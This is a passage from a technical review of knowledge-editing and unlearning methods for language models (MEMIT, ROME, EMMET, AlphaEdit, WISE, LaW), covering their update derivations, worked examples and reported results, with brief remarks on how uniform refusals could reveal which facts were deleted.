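Li and colleagues began by assigning each question a random "I don't know" sentence from a fixed set. They found that the edited models often gave refusals that misled the reader or did not address the people or things in the question. Models edited with AlphaEdit, for instance, sometimes produced stray tokens such as times of day.

The first remedy, called self-improvement, has the model write a refusal for each question before the edit. The prompt asks for an answer that mentions the entities in the question and gives three examples, including "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." The edit then uses each refusal as the target for its question.

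Twenty people gave the outputs of edited Llama 2 7B models two ratings from 1 to 5, one for trustworthiness, meaning a safe answer with nothing made up, and one for how well the refusal related to the question. An output counted only if the participant judged that the model had lost the fact. The participants were all between 21 and 32 years old and had university degrees, so they weren't representative of users in general.

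The study compared AlphaEdit with WISE, an editing method that stores its changes in a separate side memory and leaves the main weights unchanged. With self-written refusals, both methods' outputs were more relevant to the questions. Trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE, which still had the highest score. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also singles out these two methods for the quality of their refusals. However, WISE is a doubtful choice for deletion because the original answer stays in the main weights.

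The ratings are weak evidence of whether the facts were harder to obtain. To test this, Li and colleagues measured ROUGE-1, the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the model's output. The table shows the change from generic to self-written refusals for 20 deleted facts. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Deleted facts | Deleted facts, reworded | Facts to keep |
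|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.19 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.10 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.05 |

Tailored refusals helped AlphaEdit the most, halving its leakage on reworded questions. They made WISE worse at withholding the answer to the original question. MEMIT had already lost most of the facts it was supposed to keep, and with tailored refusals it lost most of the rest, perhaps because twenty different sentences are harder targets than a few stock phrases.

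### One refusal for several questions

The second recipe was designed for ROME and MEMIT. Many questions can share the same refusal, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into a single prompt and edited the model to answer it with one "I don't know". This reduces the number of edits, and so the number of vectors to compute by gradient descent.

Each method's score is 1 plus its ROUGE-1 on retained facts minus its ROUGE-1 on deleted facts. A perfect score is 2, but the unedited Llama 2 7B had a ROUGE-1 of 0.82 on these questions, so about 1.8 is a more realistic ceiling. A model that has forgotten nothing and a model that no longer works both score about 1.

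ROME and MEMIT both scored about 1.0 when they deleted 80 facts without merging, because the edits broke the model. Merging two questions at a time didn't help. With five merged at a time, which left 16 edits, Li and colleagues report scores of 1.622 for ROME and 1.632 for MEMIT, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636 without merging. (Their detailed results give MEMIT 1.646 with five merged at a time and 1.632 with four, a difference too small to matter.) With ten merged at a time, much of the forgetting failed, and ROUGE-1 on the deleted facts rose to about 0.6 for both methods.

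It is surprising that MEMIT needed this help with 80 facts, given that Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000. This may be because Li and colleagues saved compute by estimating the key covariance from 1,000 text samples, whereas Meng and colleagues used 100,000 for GPT-J. A poor estimate of what the update should leave alone would make damage more likely. The refusals were also longer than typical MEMIT targets. Merging may therefore have fixed a problem that a better-configured MEMIT wouldn't have had.

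It is also unclear why editing a string of five questions changes the answer to each one asked separately. The model may have learned to refuse questions of that sort in general, which would be consistent with MEMIT's ROUGE-1 score on retained facts falling from about 0.82 before the edit to 0.70 after it. Even with five questions per prompt, erasing the Wiki-Latest facts that GPT-J knows would take about 8,000 merged prompts, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

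### Does a uniform refusal reveal what was deleted?

Anyone who can query a model can try a long list of names and note which ones trigger the replacement. "Dummy" is the easiest replacement to detect, because no unedited model would continue "James Gobbo resides in" that way, so a single query reveals the deletion. Ending the text in the middle of a sentence is almost as conspicuous.

An ordinary refusal is harder to spot, because chat models also refuse when they have never learned the answer. But the better known the fact is, the more suspicious a refusal looks. "I don't know" is an unremarkable answer to a question about an obscure person's address. One of the examples in Li and colleagues' prompt, however, is a refusal to name the capital of Singapore, and anyone who got that reply from a capable model would suspect tampering. Self-written refusals vary in wording, which makes them harder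 to find with a text search, but refusing to state a well-known fact is suspicious however it is worded.

An attacker can learn which facts were deleted this way, but not the answers themselves. The list of deleted facts can still do harm, because it may reveal that a particular person asked for a deletion or which topics a developer considers dangerous. The attacker can also use it to decide where it is worth searching the hidden states.

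False answers better conceal which facts were erased, but they misinform everyone who asks. Even false answers offer little protection when the original weights are public, as they are for GPT-J and Llama 2, because anyone can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers.

None of the studies discussed here measured how easily an outsider could reconstruct a forget set from refusals. One possible defence is to add decoys, facts that nobody asked to remove, and give them the same refusal. An outsider would then be less sure which refusals reflected real requests, but the model would lose some harmless knowledge and the update would have to cover more facts.

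## Computing the weight update

Once every fact has a key and a target value, the next step is to compute a new W_out that maps each key to its target value and otherwise behaves as before. Meng and colleagues derived the formula MEMIT uses for this.

### Deriving the formula

K and V again hold the keys and values that the layer has already stored. Kₑ and Vₑ hold the keys and target values of the facts to edit, with one column per fact. MEMIT looks for the matrix W that minimises

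‖WK − V‖² + ‖WKₑ − Vₑ‖².

The first term is the error on the old memories and the second is the error on the new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations, the standard condition for a least-squares optimum:

W(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = VKᵀ + VₑKₑᵀ.

Now write W as W₀ + Δ, the original matrix plus a change. If pretraining left W₀ at the optimum for the old memories, then W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting that equation leaves

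Δ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = VₑKₑᵀ − W₀KₑKₑᵀ.

With R = Vₑ − W₀Kₑ, the solution is

Δ = RKₑᵀ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹.

The formula no longer contains the old values V, and the old keys appear only in the key covariance KKᵀ, which researchers can estimate from ordinary text.

When Δ is applied to an incoming key k, its factors act from right to left. The inverse shrinks the parts of k that are common in ordinary text or among the edited keys. Multiplying by Kₑᵀ then gives one score per fact, which measures how similar the result is to that fact's edited key. Each column of R is the gap between a fact's target value and its current output, and the change in the output is the sum of these gaps weighted by the scores. A key that resembles none of the edited keys has scores near zero, so its output barely changes.

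The size of the matrix to invert does not depend on the length of the list. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so the matrix is 6,400 by 6,400. This size also limits how many independent facts one update can hold.

An estimate from sample text gives the average of kkᵀ for one key. KKᵀ is a sum over all the keys the layer has stored, and nobody knows how many there are. Meng and colleagues therefore multiply the average by a constant λ, which they choose by experiment:

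C = KKᵀ ≈ λ E[kkᵀ].

In effect, λ is the number of old keys that the update protects. With λ = 15,000 and 10,000 facts to edit, the old keys outnumber the new ones by three to two.

When the objective is used for deletion, its two terms can conflict. If the model knows where James Gobbo lives, his key is presumably already a column of K, paired with the value that leads to "Toorak". The first term then rewards keeping that value while the second rewards replacing it, and the solution lies somewhere in between.

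### One fact exactly, or many approximately

ROME, which edits one fact in one layer, treats the target as a hard constraint. It minimises ‖WK − V‖² subject to Wk = v, where k is the fact's key and v its target value. Meng and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for constrained problems, and the result is

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), with r = v − W₀k.

Multiplying this Δ by k gives exactly r, so the edited layer returns v. Scaling C by any λ leaves Δ unchanged because λ cancels, so ROME doesn't require choosing λ. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. Editing a thousand facts with ROME takes a thousand updates, and each can disturb earlier edits. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME performed well up to 10 edits and had begun to degrade at 32.

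MEMIT replaces the constraint with a squared error, which allows any number of facts in one calculation. For a single fact its formula simplifies to

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + a), with a = kᵀC⁻¹k.

MEMIT's update differs from ROME's only in that the denominator is 1 + a instead of a. So for one fact in one layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by a/(1 + a), and it moves the output that fraction of the way to the target. The number a is large if ordinary text contains few keys like k, because there is little to protect, and small if it contains many.

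### A worked example

Suppose each key and value has two entries and W₀ is the identity matrix, so it maps every key to itself. Let C = λI, which means that ordinary text uses all directions equally. The fact to erase has the key (1, 0), and its target value is (0, 0).

The gap r is (−1, 0), and the matrix to invert has λ + 1 and λ on its diagonal. Δ then has −1/(λ + 1) in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The edited matrix therefore multiplies the first entry of any key by λ/(λ + 1) and leaves the second unchanged. The table also shows the effect on a nearby key, (0.8, 0.6), which might belong to another Australian politician.

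| Update | First entry of the erased key's output (was 1, target 0) | Shift in the nearby key's output |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, λ = 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| ROME | 0 | 0.80 |

With λ = 4, a is 0.25 and the output moves only a fifth of the way to the target. With λ = 0.25, a is 4 and it moves four-fifths of the way. For any λ, the output at the nearby key shifts by 0.8 times the change at the erased key. Raising λ therefore reduces collateral damage only by weakening the deletion in the same proportion.

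*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) calls the two failures UnderEdit and OverEdit, and one remedy in its title is to repeat the edit. Three rounds at λ = 4 would lower the erased key's output to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, but would also increase the nearby key's shift to 0.16, 0.29 and 0.39. In this example, repeating the edit has the same effect as using a smaller λ.

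The shape of C is what can change the rate of exchange. For any other key k′, the shift is

r kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + a),

which is small if C⁻¹ makes k and k′ nearly unrelated. Suppose ordinary text contains many keys in the direction of the nearby key n = (0.8, 0.6), so that C = 0.25I + 4nnᵀ. The erased key's output now falls to 0.39, while the nearby key shifts by only 0.07. The cost falls on directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The key (0.6, −0.8) shifts by 0.93, compared with 0.48 under C = 0.25I. A covariance estimated from Wikipedia presumably protects encyclopedic text better than it protects computer code or dialogue.

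### Would a hard constraint delete more cleanly?

MEMIT's shortfall suggests that a mass deletion should use ROME's hard constraint for the whole list. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derived such a method and named it EMMET. Its update is

Δ = R(KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹KₑᵀC⁻¹.

EMMET performed almost identically to MEMIT when inserting up to 10,000 facts at once into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and it degraded the Llama model's other abilities to a similar degree. "A Unified Framework for Model Editing" concludes that a stronger constraint doesn't make edits more accurate. It explains that each key is an average over several random contexts and so only approximates the key the model will compute in use. Hitting the target exactly for an approximate key therefore gains little.

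Some of the similarity follows from the algebra, however. The inverse in EMMET's formula is numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 to each diagonal entry before inverting. MEMIT's formula can take the same form:

Δ = R(KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ + I)⁻¹KₑᵀC⁻¹.

This adds 1, instead of 0.1, to each diagonal entry. EMMET as run is therefore MEMIT with a λ one-tenth as large, and it no longer enforces a hard constraint. This is consistent with both methods reaching the same peak performance and with EMMET needing a larger λ to get there.

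Their comparison of single edits is better evidence, because ROME does impose a hard constraint. They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, in one layer. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on the original prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT nearly matched ROME on the original prompts (99.6% against 100%) but fell behind on paraphrases (91.7% against 96.7%). A partial move toward the target may be enough to change the answer to the original prompt but not to its paraphrases.

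### The full procedure

MEMIT also differs from ROME in dividing the change among several layers. The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a range of MLP layers. Meng and colleagues used layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

2. Run about 100,000 samples of ordinary text through the model. At each chosen layer, average kkᵀ over the vectors that enter W_out. One estimate per model is enough.

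3. Multiply each average by λ to get C.

4. For every fact, use gradient descent to find the hidden state z at the top chosen layer that makes the model produce the replacement target.

5. Start at the lowest chosen layer and collect each fact's key there, averaged over several random pieces of preceding text.

6. Measure the gap between z and the current hidden state at the top layer. Divide it by the number of layers still to edit, including the present one. These vectors are the columns of R.

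7. Compute Δ and add it to W_out.

8. Move up one layer and repeat steps 5 to 7 with the partly edited model, until the top layer is done.

The keys need recomputing because a change in layer 3 alters the hidden states that enter layer 4. Recomputing the gap lets later layers make up for earlier shortfalls. In GPT-J, the calculation assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on, until layer 8 receives the rest. If each layer achieves half of its assigned change and all changes reach the top layer unaltered, the six layers together close 77% of the gap, whereas one layer would close 50%.

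Meng and colleagues spread the edit across several layers because smaller changes to the weights tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, editing more layers improved success on both the original prompts and paraphrases, and did less harm to neighbouring facts. Editing late layers, or attention instead of the MLP, gave considerably worse results.

Gupta and colleagues tested MEMIT on a single layer to separate the effect of its update formula from that of spreading the edit over several layers. The single-layer version handled batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, spreading the edit helped both GPT models but not Llama.

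### Choosing λ

Meng and colleagues measured the trade-off on GPT-J. As λ rose, the edits did less damage to neighbouring facts and fluency, but fewer of them succeeded. The combined score was highest at a λ of around 10,000, but they chose 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX.

For washing with MEMIT, Wang and colleagues mostly used larger values:

| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | Wiki-Latest |
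|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| GPT-J | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

They report that these settings removed many facts while mostly preserving reasoning. A longer list needs a larger λ, because every fact adds to KₑKₑᵀ and the old keys would otherwise lose weight. But the chosen values of λ aren't proportional to list length. Dividing λ by the number of known facts gives about 26 protected keys per erased fact for zsRE on GPT-J, and only 2.5 for Wiki-Latest on the same model.

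MEMIT erased the zsRE facts most completely, even though they were deleted with the strongest protection. About 5% of the known zsRE facts remained in each model, compared with about 20% for CounterFact and 25% to 30% for Wiki-Latest. So a high λ can't be the main reason that the largest deletion, Wiki-Latest, was the least complete. A more likely reason is the number of facts that had to be erased by changing the same matrices, although the lists also differ in content.

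The effect of a given λ also depends on the model, because kᵀE[kkᵀ]⁻¹k, averaged over the text used for the estimate, equals the number of entries in a key. In GPT-J, that number is 16,384. At λ = 15,000, a key with this average value has a ≈ 1.1, so a single-layer edit of one fact moves the output about halfway to the target. At λ = 100,000, the edit moves it 14% of the way.

A real deletion is more effective than that because the names of obscure people probably produce unusual keys, with a larger a, and because facts with similar keys and the same replacement reinforce one another. If ten facts shared the average key and the same target, a would be ten times as large, and the output would move 62% of the way to the target even at λ = 100,000. An editor could compute a for each fact beforehand to find those the update will barely change.

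### Results at 10,000 edits

In their largest test, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact. The first two columns of results show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the third shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for a neighbouring subject. The fluency score falls when the generated text becomes repetitive.

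| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 620 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 606 |

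ROME scored about 50%, which is chance level for choosing between the two answers. Fine-tuning taught the model the new answers but ruined its ability to write. MEMIT avoided both problems, a large advance at the time because earlier work had edited at most 75 facts.

The figures are weaker evidence of deletion. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, so the old answer could still be the model's second choice. For more than a tenth of the paraphrases, the old answer remained more likely than the new one. The loss on neighbouring facts, almost 10 percentage points in GPT-J, is the same collateral shift as in the worked example, but at full scale.

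A stricter test used 10,000 true facts from zsRE and required the right answer to be the model's top prediction. MEMIT reached 96.7% on the edited prompts and 89.7% on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. These facts were chosen at random, so their keys were probably further from the edited keys than the keys of CounterFact's neighbours were.

A real forget set mixes many relations, which seems to do no harm. When Meng and colleagues edited facts from two relations together in one batch of up to 700, the results were close to the average of those from editing each relation separately.

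### Moving to newer models

The algebra doesn't require GPT-J, or even a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices inside Mamba, an architecture without attention. The practical choices are harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues tried to adapt MEMIT to Llama 2 7B and could not raise its efficacy above 0.75, compared with the 0.96 or more that they cite for GPT-2 and GPT-J. They suspected that the cause was the choice of layers, the value of λ, or a mismatch between Llama's training data and WikiText, which they had used to estimate the covariance. They did not pursue this, and ran their washing experiments only on GPT-2 and GPT-J.

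Gupta and colleagues scored 99.6% with MEMIT on Llama 2 7B, so the method can work on that model, at least for one fact at a time. They took their settings from earlier work on Llama. When Dong and colleagues ran MEMIT on Qwen2.5, they likewise took their choice of layers from EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit.

Published settings still vary considerably. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used a much smaller λ for LLaMA than for GPT-J. *MEMOIR* (2025) kept GPT-J's λ for two newer models, and *REACT* (2025) did the same but used a far smaller text sample.

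| Source | Model | Layers | λ | Text samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 3–8 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 6–10 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* | LLaMA | 5–10 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| *MEMOIR* | Llama 3, Mistral | 4–8 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| *REACT* | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 4–8 | 15,000 | 3,000 |

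*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing doesn't identify the best layers to edit, and selects layers by editing performance instead. It chose layers 4 and 5 for Mistral 7B and layers 2 to 4 for GPT-J, half as many as Meng and colleagues edited in GPT-J.

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific diagnosis, which concerns the step that spreads the update across layers. MEMIT finds a vector for the top layer and then uses a fraction of it in the lower ones, but a direction that produces the new answer at layer 8 may not produce it at layer 4.

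They tested this by adding each layer's share to its MLP output and measuring how far the probability of the new answer rose. The increase was close to the maximum of 1 at the top layer, below 0.7 at all the others and below 0.1 at the lowest. This is a strict test for the lowest layer, which receives only a fifth or a sixth of the vector and isn't meant to produce the answer alone. The vectors' directions are better evidence. The further a layer was from the top, the less its new value resembled, in direction, one found by gradient descent at that layer.

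They also derive an upper bound on the weight error. The bound grows with L − l, the distance between the edited layer l and the top layer L, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the error grows. The bound is also loose, since the same argument works with (L − l)/(L − l + 1) in place of L − l, and that fraction never exceeds 1.

Their remedy, BLUE, edits only the lowest and highest layers of the range and runs gradient descent separately for each. Two layers are enough because the first edit produces most of the required change. When they edited every layer of GPT-J this way, gradient descent needed an average of 10.5 steps at the first layer, 1.7 at the second and almost none after that.

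For the main test, they inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 successive batches of 100:

| Model | Edits successful, MEMIT | With BLUE | Neighbouring facts, MEMIT | With BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7% | 98.3% | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-J | 98.6% | 99.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 99.6% | 51.6% | 83.8% |

Most of the benefit was on Llama 3, where plain MEMIT did about as badly as Wang and colleagues had found on Llama 2. This also agrees with Gupta and colleagues' observation that spreading didn't help Llama. But spreading can't fully explain the poor results, because AlphaEdit spreads its edits in the same way and reached 98.9% on Llama 3 without BLUE, by restricting the update to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Damage also accumulates over successive batches, which a single joint update avoids, so BLUE may matter less for a deletion done in one step.

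Two studies found further problems on recent models. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that MEMIT overfits to the edited fact on Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3.5 when tested with questions about the same subject or relation. After a deletion, such overfitting could make a model also refuse harmless questions about Gobbo. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) traces the loss of this ability to MEMIT's joint update on a Qwen model. No single layer's change reproduced the full effect, so leaving out one badly chosen layer is unlikely to fully fix the problem.

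These experiments on newer models all inserted facts, and far fewer than a mass deletion involves. Li and colleagues' longest run on Llama 3 made 3,000 edits, about 7% of the number of facts that Wang and colleagues tried to erase from GPT-J.

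## Deleting without a replacement: the Large Scale Washing method

MEMIT can delete a fact only by overwriting it with another association. Wang and colleagues designed LaW to remove facts without choosing what the model should say instead. The method still starts from a MEMIT update, and its results are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much that update contributes to them.

### From refitting the matrix to disrupting it

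The derivation treats W₀ as the least-squares fit to all the keys and values that the layer has stored. Let K_w hold the keys of the facts to wash and V_w their values. Removing these from K and V leaves the remaining keys Kᵣ and values Vᵣ. Deletion should then produce the matrix that best fits what remains, so the ideal update minimises

‖(W₀ + Δ)Kᵣ − Vᵣ‖².

This is a one-layer version of the retraining standard. If the other memories had stayed the same, pretraining without the washed facts would have produced this matrix.

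The problem has a closed-form solution, but computing it requires Vᵣ, and nobody can recover the values a layer stored during pretraining. Wang and colleagues therefore take the error on all memories and subtract γ times the error on the washed ones:

‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² − γ‖(W₀ + Δ)K_w − V_w‖².

With γ = 1, this is the ideal objective again. Because W₀ already fits K and V optimally, the first term equals ‖ΔK‖² plus a constant. V_w is unknown too, so Wang and colleagues replace it with W₀K_w, the layer's current output for the washed keys. The objective becomes

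‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔK_w‖².

The replacement of V_w has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Solving the ideal problem gives

Δ = −(V_w − W₀K_w)K_wᵀ(KKᵀ − K_wK_wᵀ)⁻¹.

The ideal update thus depends only on the gap between the stored values and the current outputs, and the replacement sets that gap to zero. With γ = 1, the best Δ is then zero, so the model keeps every fact. Similarly, if a straight line is fitted to a set of points, removing a point that lies on the line doesn't move it.

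A larger γ doesn't solve the problem. Up to some threshold, zero remains the best update. Beyond it, scaling Δ up lowers the objective without limit, so no best update exists. Wang and colleagues say only that the trade-off "might be hard to achieve" in this form, and they turn one of the two terms into a constraint:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β.

The goal has now changed from finding the matrix the model would have had without the facts to disrupting the outputs for the washed keys as much as possible, while limiting the disruption of everything else.

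A practical advantage of the constraint is that applying it doesn't require MEMIT's λ. The constraint depends on K only through the key covariance, and the unknown number of stored keys cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator. The MEMIT update that LaW starts from still needs λ.

### The procedure

LaW goes through the same range of layers as MEMIT, from lowest to highest. At each layer it works as follows.

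1. Ask the model every fact still on the list, and drop those it no longer answers correctly.

2. Take MEMIT's update for this layer, Δ₀, with the end-of-text token as the replacement target.

3. Measure how much Δ₀ disturbs ordinary text, β₀ = ‖Δ₀K‖² / ‖K‖², and set β = 1.1β₀.

4. Run each prompt through the model and collect the vector that enters W_out at the prompt's last token. These vectors are the columns of K_w.

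5. Starting from Δ₀, adjust Δ step by step to increase ‖ΔK_w‖² while keeping the disturbance within β.

6. Add Δ to W_out.

So LaW begins with a closed-form update but is not a closed-form method overall. Because β measures a squared quantity, limiting it to 1.1β₀ means the update's effect on ordinary text can be at most about 5% larger than MEMIT's.

The paper's implementation appendix lists learning rates for the competing training methods but gives neither a learning rate nor a number of steps for LaW. Anyone repeating the experiments needs the code, which the GitHub user wangyu-ustc (2024) released as *Large Scale Washing*. It extends MEMIT's code and takes the end-of-text token as a setting. Its example commands for GPT-2 XL load the CounterFact settings file for all three lists, but the paper reports a λ five times as large for Wiki-Latest, so the value the program uses is worth checking.

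### Keys from the end of the prompt

In the prompt "James Gobbo resides in", MEMIT takes its key at "Gobbo", but LaW takes its washed key at the last token, "in". Gobbo's residence and profession therefore have different keys, which should reduce the conflict that Dong and colleagues found between facts about the same subject.

The choice also has drawbacks. If the causal-tracing account is right and the model looks up the fact at the subject's name, the edited layers may not be retrieving "Toorak" at the word "in". A large change at that word can still spoil the answer, because the model predicts the next word from that token's hidden state. But it would leave the lookup at "Gobbo" intact, apart from whatever the MEMIT start does to it.

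The key at the end of the prompt also depends on the wording. "James Gobbo resides in" and "The home of James Gobbo is in" end in the same word, but the hidden states at that word differ because the sentences do. MEMIT's key doesn't depend on anything after the name.

### The exact optimum changes one direction

Wang and colleagues' maximisation problem has an exact solution, although they describe it as non-convex and very sensitive to its starting point. The argument for an exact solution is not theirs, but it needs only their objective and standard linear algebra.

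The objective measures how far the outputs move, and ‖ΔK_w‖² is the same for Δ and −Δ. If one update pushes the outputs away from the right answers, its negative pushes them the opposite way by the same amount and gets the same score, so the objective doesn't distinguish erasing "Toorak" from making it more likely.

To find the optimum, write A = K_wK_wᵀ and C = KKᵀ. Both quantities in the problem are sums over the rows of Δ. A row d adds dAdᵀ to the change on the washed keys and dCdᵀ to the disturbance of ordinary text. The best ratio of change to disturbance comes from the direction x that solves

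Ax = μCx

with the largest possible μ. Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenvalue problem. Any part of the disturbance budget that goes to another direction achieves less change, so at the optimum every row of Δ is a multiple of xᵀ:

Δ = u xᵀ.

The exact optimum therefore has rank one unless two directions tie for the largest μ. It changes the output for a key k by (xᵀk)u, so all outputs move along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key. A fact whose key is at right angles to x doesn't change. The budget fixes the length of u but not its direction.

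A small example shows why this is a problem. Suppose two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ordinary text uses the second direction slightly more, so that C has 1 and 1.1 on its diagonal. Let the budget for ‖ΔK‖² be 1. An update that treats both facts equally changes each output by a squared distance of 0.476, for a total of 0.952. Using the whole budget on the first fact gives a total of 1. The exact optimum therefore scores 5% better but leaves the second fact untouched.

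Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, reach the same conclusion about a closely related problem. They train a small auxiliary model to recognise questions about deleted data so that a filter can redirect them, without erasing anything from the main model. To choose how to train the auxiliary model, they maximise the change in its behaviour on the deleted data while limiting the change elsewhere. They show that the solution is the leading generalised eigenvector and that the limit affects only the size of the step. To get several directions, they add a constraint that requires k independent ones, each changing behaviour on the retained data by the same amount.

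A similar constraint could give LaW an exact solution that covers many facts. But it wouldn't determine which direction to push the outputs, so the method would again need some kind of target.

A rank-one update might have some use for washing. All the washed keys come from the ends of short factual prompts, so x could capture whatever distinguishes such prompts from ordinary text. The update would then disrupt most of the listed facts, but it would probably also disrupt unlisted facts in the same format, which a deletion is supposed to leave intact.

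### How much the starting point contributes

Wang and colleagues compared two starting points on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's update and a matrix of small random numbers. Both runs used a fixed limit of β = 0.2. The table shows the share of known facts that the model still answered.

| Starting point | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.45% | 91.58% |
| MEMIT's update | 0.08% | 12.58% |

On zsRE, 1,072 facts remained after the random start and one remained after the MEMIT start, with the same objective and limit.

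Wang and colleagues suggest that the random run got stuck in a local optimum, but the objective as written has no poor local optima. When a quadratic function is maximised under a quadratic constraint of this kind, every stationary point other than the global optimum is a saddle point, and a small perturbation is enough to escape it.

Two other explanations fit the result, and the ablation can't distinguish between them. The random run may have stopped too early, because its starting matrix disturbs ordinary text by only about 0.0016 on the scale of β, less than 1% of what the limit allows. Or it may have come close to the exact optimum, a rank-one update in an arbitrary output direction, which failed to remove most of the answers. In both cases, MEMIT's update provides two things the objective doesn't: a change that covers many separate facts and a direction in which to push each output.

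Starting from the MEMIT update, the optimisation first strengthens the parts of the update that affect the washed keys most relative to ordinary text. With enough steps, it would discard the other parts and the update would approach rank one. LaW's good results therefore probably depend on stopping well before the optimum. The washed model's answers support this, since outputs as different as "Denmark", "None" and "iban chat" would be surprising if every output had moved along the same line. Computing the singular values of a finished LaW update would settle the question by showing how many directions it significantly changes.

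### How many facts remain

Wang and colleagues found that LaW, with the standard limit of 1.1β₀, left fewer known facts intact than MEMIT on all three lists and in both models. The table gives the share of known facts that each model still answered afterwards, with the approximate number of facts in brackets. Where the paper gives conflicting figures, the table shows both.

| Model and list | Left by MEMIT | Left by LaW |
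|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 4.6% (56) | 0.5% or 0.6% (6 or 7) |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 19.3% (710) | 10.9% or 11.6% (400 or 430) |
| GPT-2 XL, Wiki-Latest | 29.7% (8,000) | 19.3% (5,200) |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 5.5% (108) | 0% or 4.5% (0 or 89) |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 20.6% (1,170) | 3.1% or 8.6% (170 or 490) |
| GPT-J, Wiki-Latest | 25.4% (10,200) | 13.9% (5,600) |

On the largest list, LaW left about 35% fewer facts than MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and about 45% fewer in GPT-J. This is a clear improvement, but a model that still answers more than 5,000 of the listed questions in their original wording fails even the output standard for those facts. A one-in-seven chance that a given detail survives would be hard to defend when handling a privacy request.

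The contradictions for GPT-J are large enough to matter, unlike those for GPT-2 XL. In the conference version of the paper, the main table gives forgetting results of 0.0000 for zsRE and 0.0305 for CounterFact, while the appendix gives 0.0454 and 0.0864 for what should be the same experiments. An earlier version of the main table also contained the higher figures, so Wang and colleagues may have rerun the experiments and updated only one table. But the average reasoning scores next to the new figures match the averages of the appendix's individual scores to four decimal places. The main table may therefore combine forgetting results from one run with reasoning results from another.

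Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the appendix figures are safer to use. With them, LaW's advantage over MEMIT on zsRE with GPT-J shrinks from 108 facts to about 19. The Wiki-Latest forgetting scores match in both places.

LaW did less well on a second measure, QA-F1, by which it forgot slightly less than MEMIT for GPT-J on Wiki-Latest (0.085 against 0.075, where lower is better). QA-F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's output and the recorded answer, so partial matches also raise the score. One possible reason for LaW's higher score is that its outputs tend to continue with plausible text. If the recorded answer is "in Portuguese", an output of "in Spanish" shares a word with it, while an output that stops at once shares none.

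### Rephrased questions

Wang and colleagues also asked the washed models rephrased versions of the zsRE and CounterFact questions. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model and list | Before washing | After MEMIT | After LaW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 67.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
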